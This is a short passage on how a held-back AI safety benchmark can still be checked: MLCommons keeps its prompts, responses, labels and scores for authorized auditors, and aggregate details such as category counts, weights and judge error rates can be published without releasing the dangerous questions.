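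Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to check, so someone outside the organization needs to see the material. MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses, human labels and scores for authorized auditors and researchers. An auditor could confirm that the biology prompts cover what the threat model describes, that specialists agree with the grading, and that the benign counterparts are benign. The organization can publish the number of prompts in each category, the method for choosing them, the weights, the judge's error rates and the results of the leave-one-category-out test without revealing any dangerous questions.
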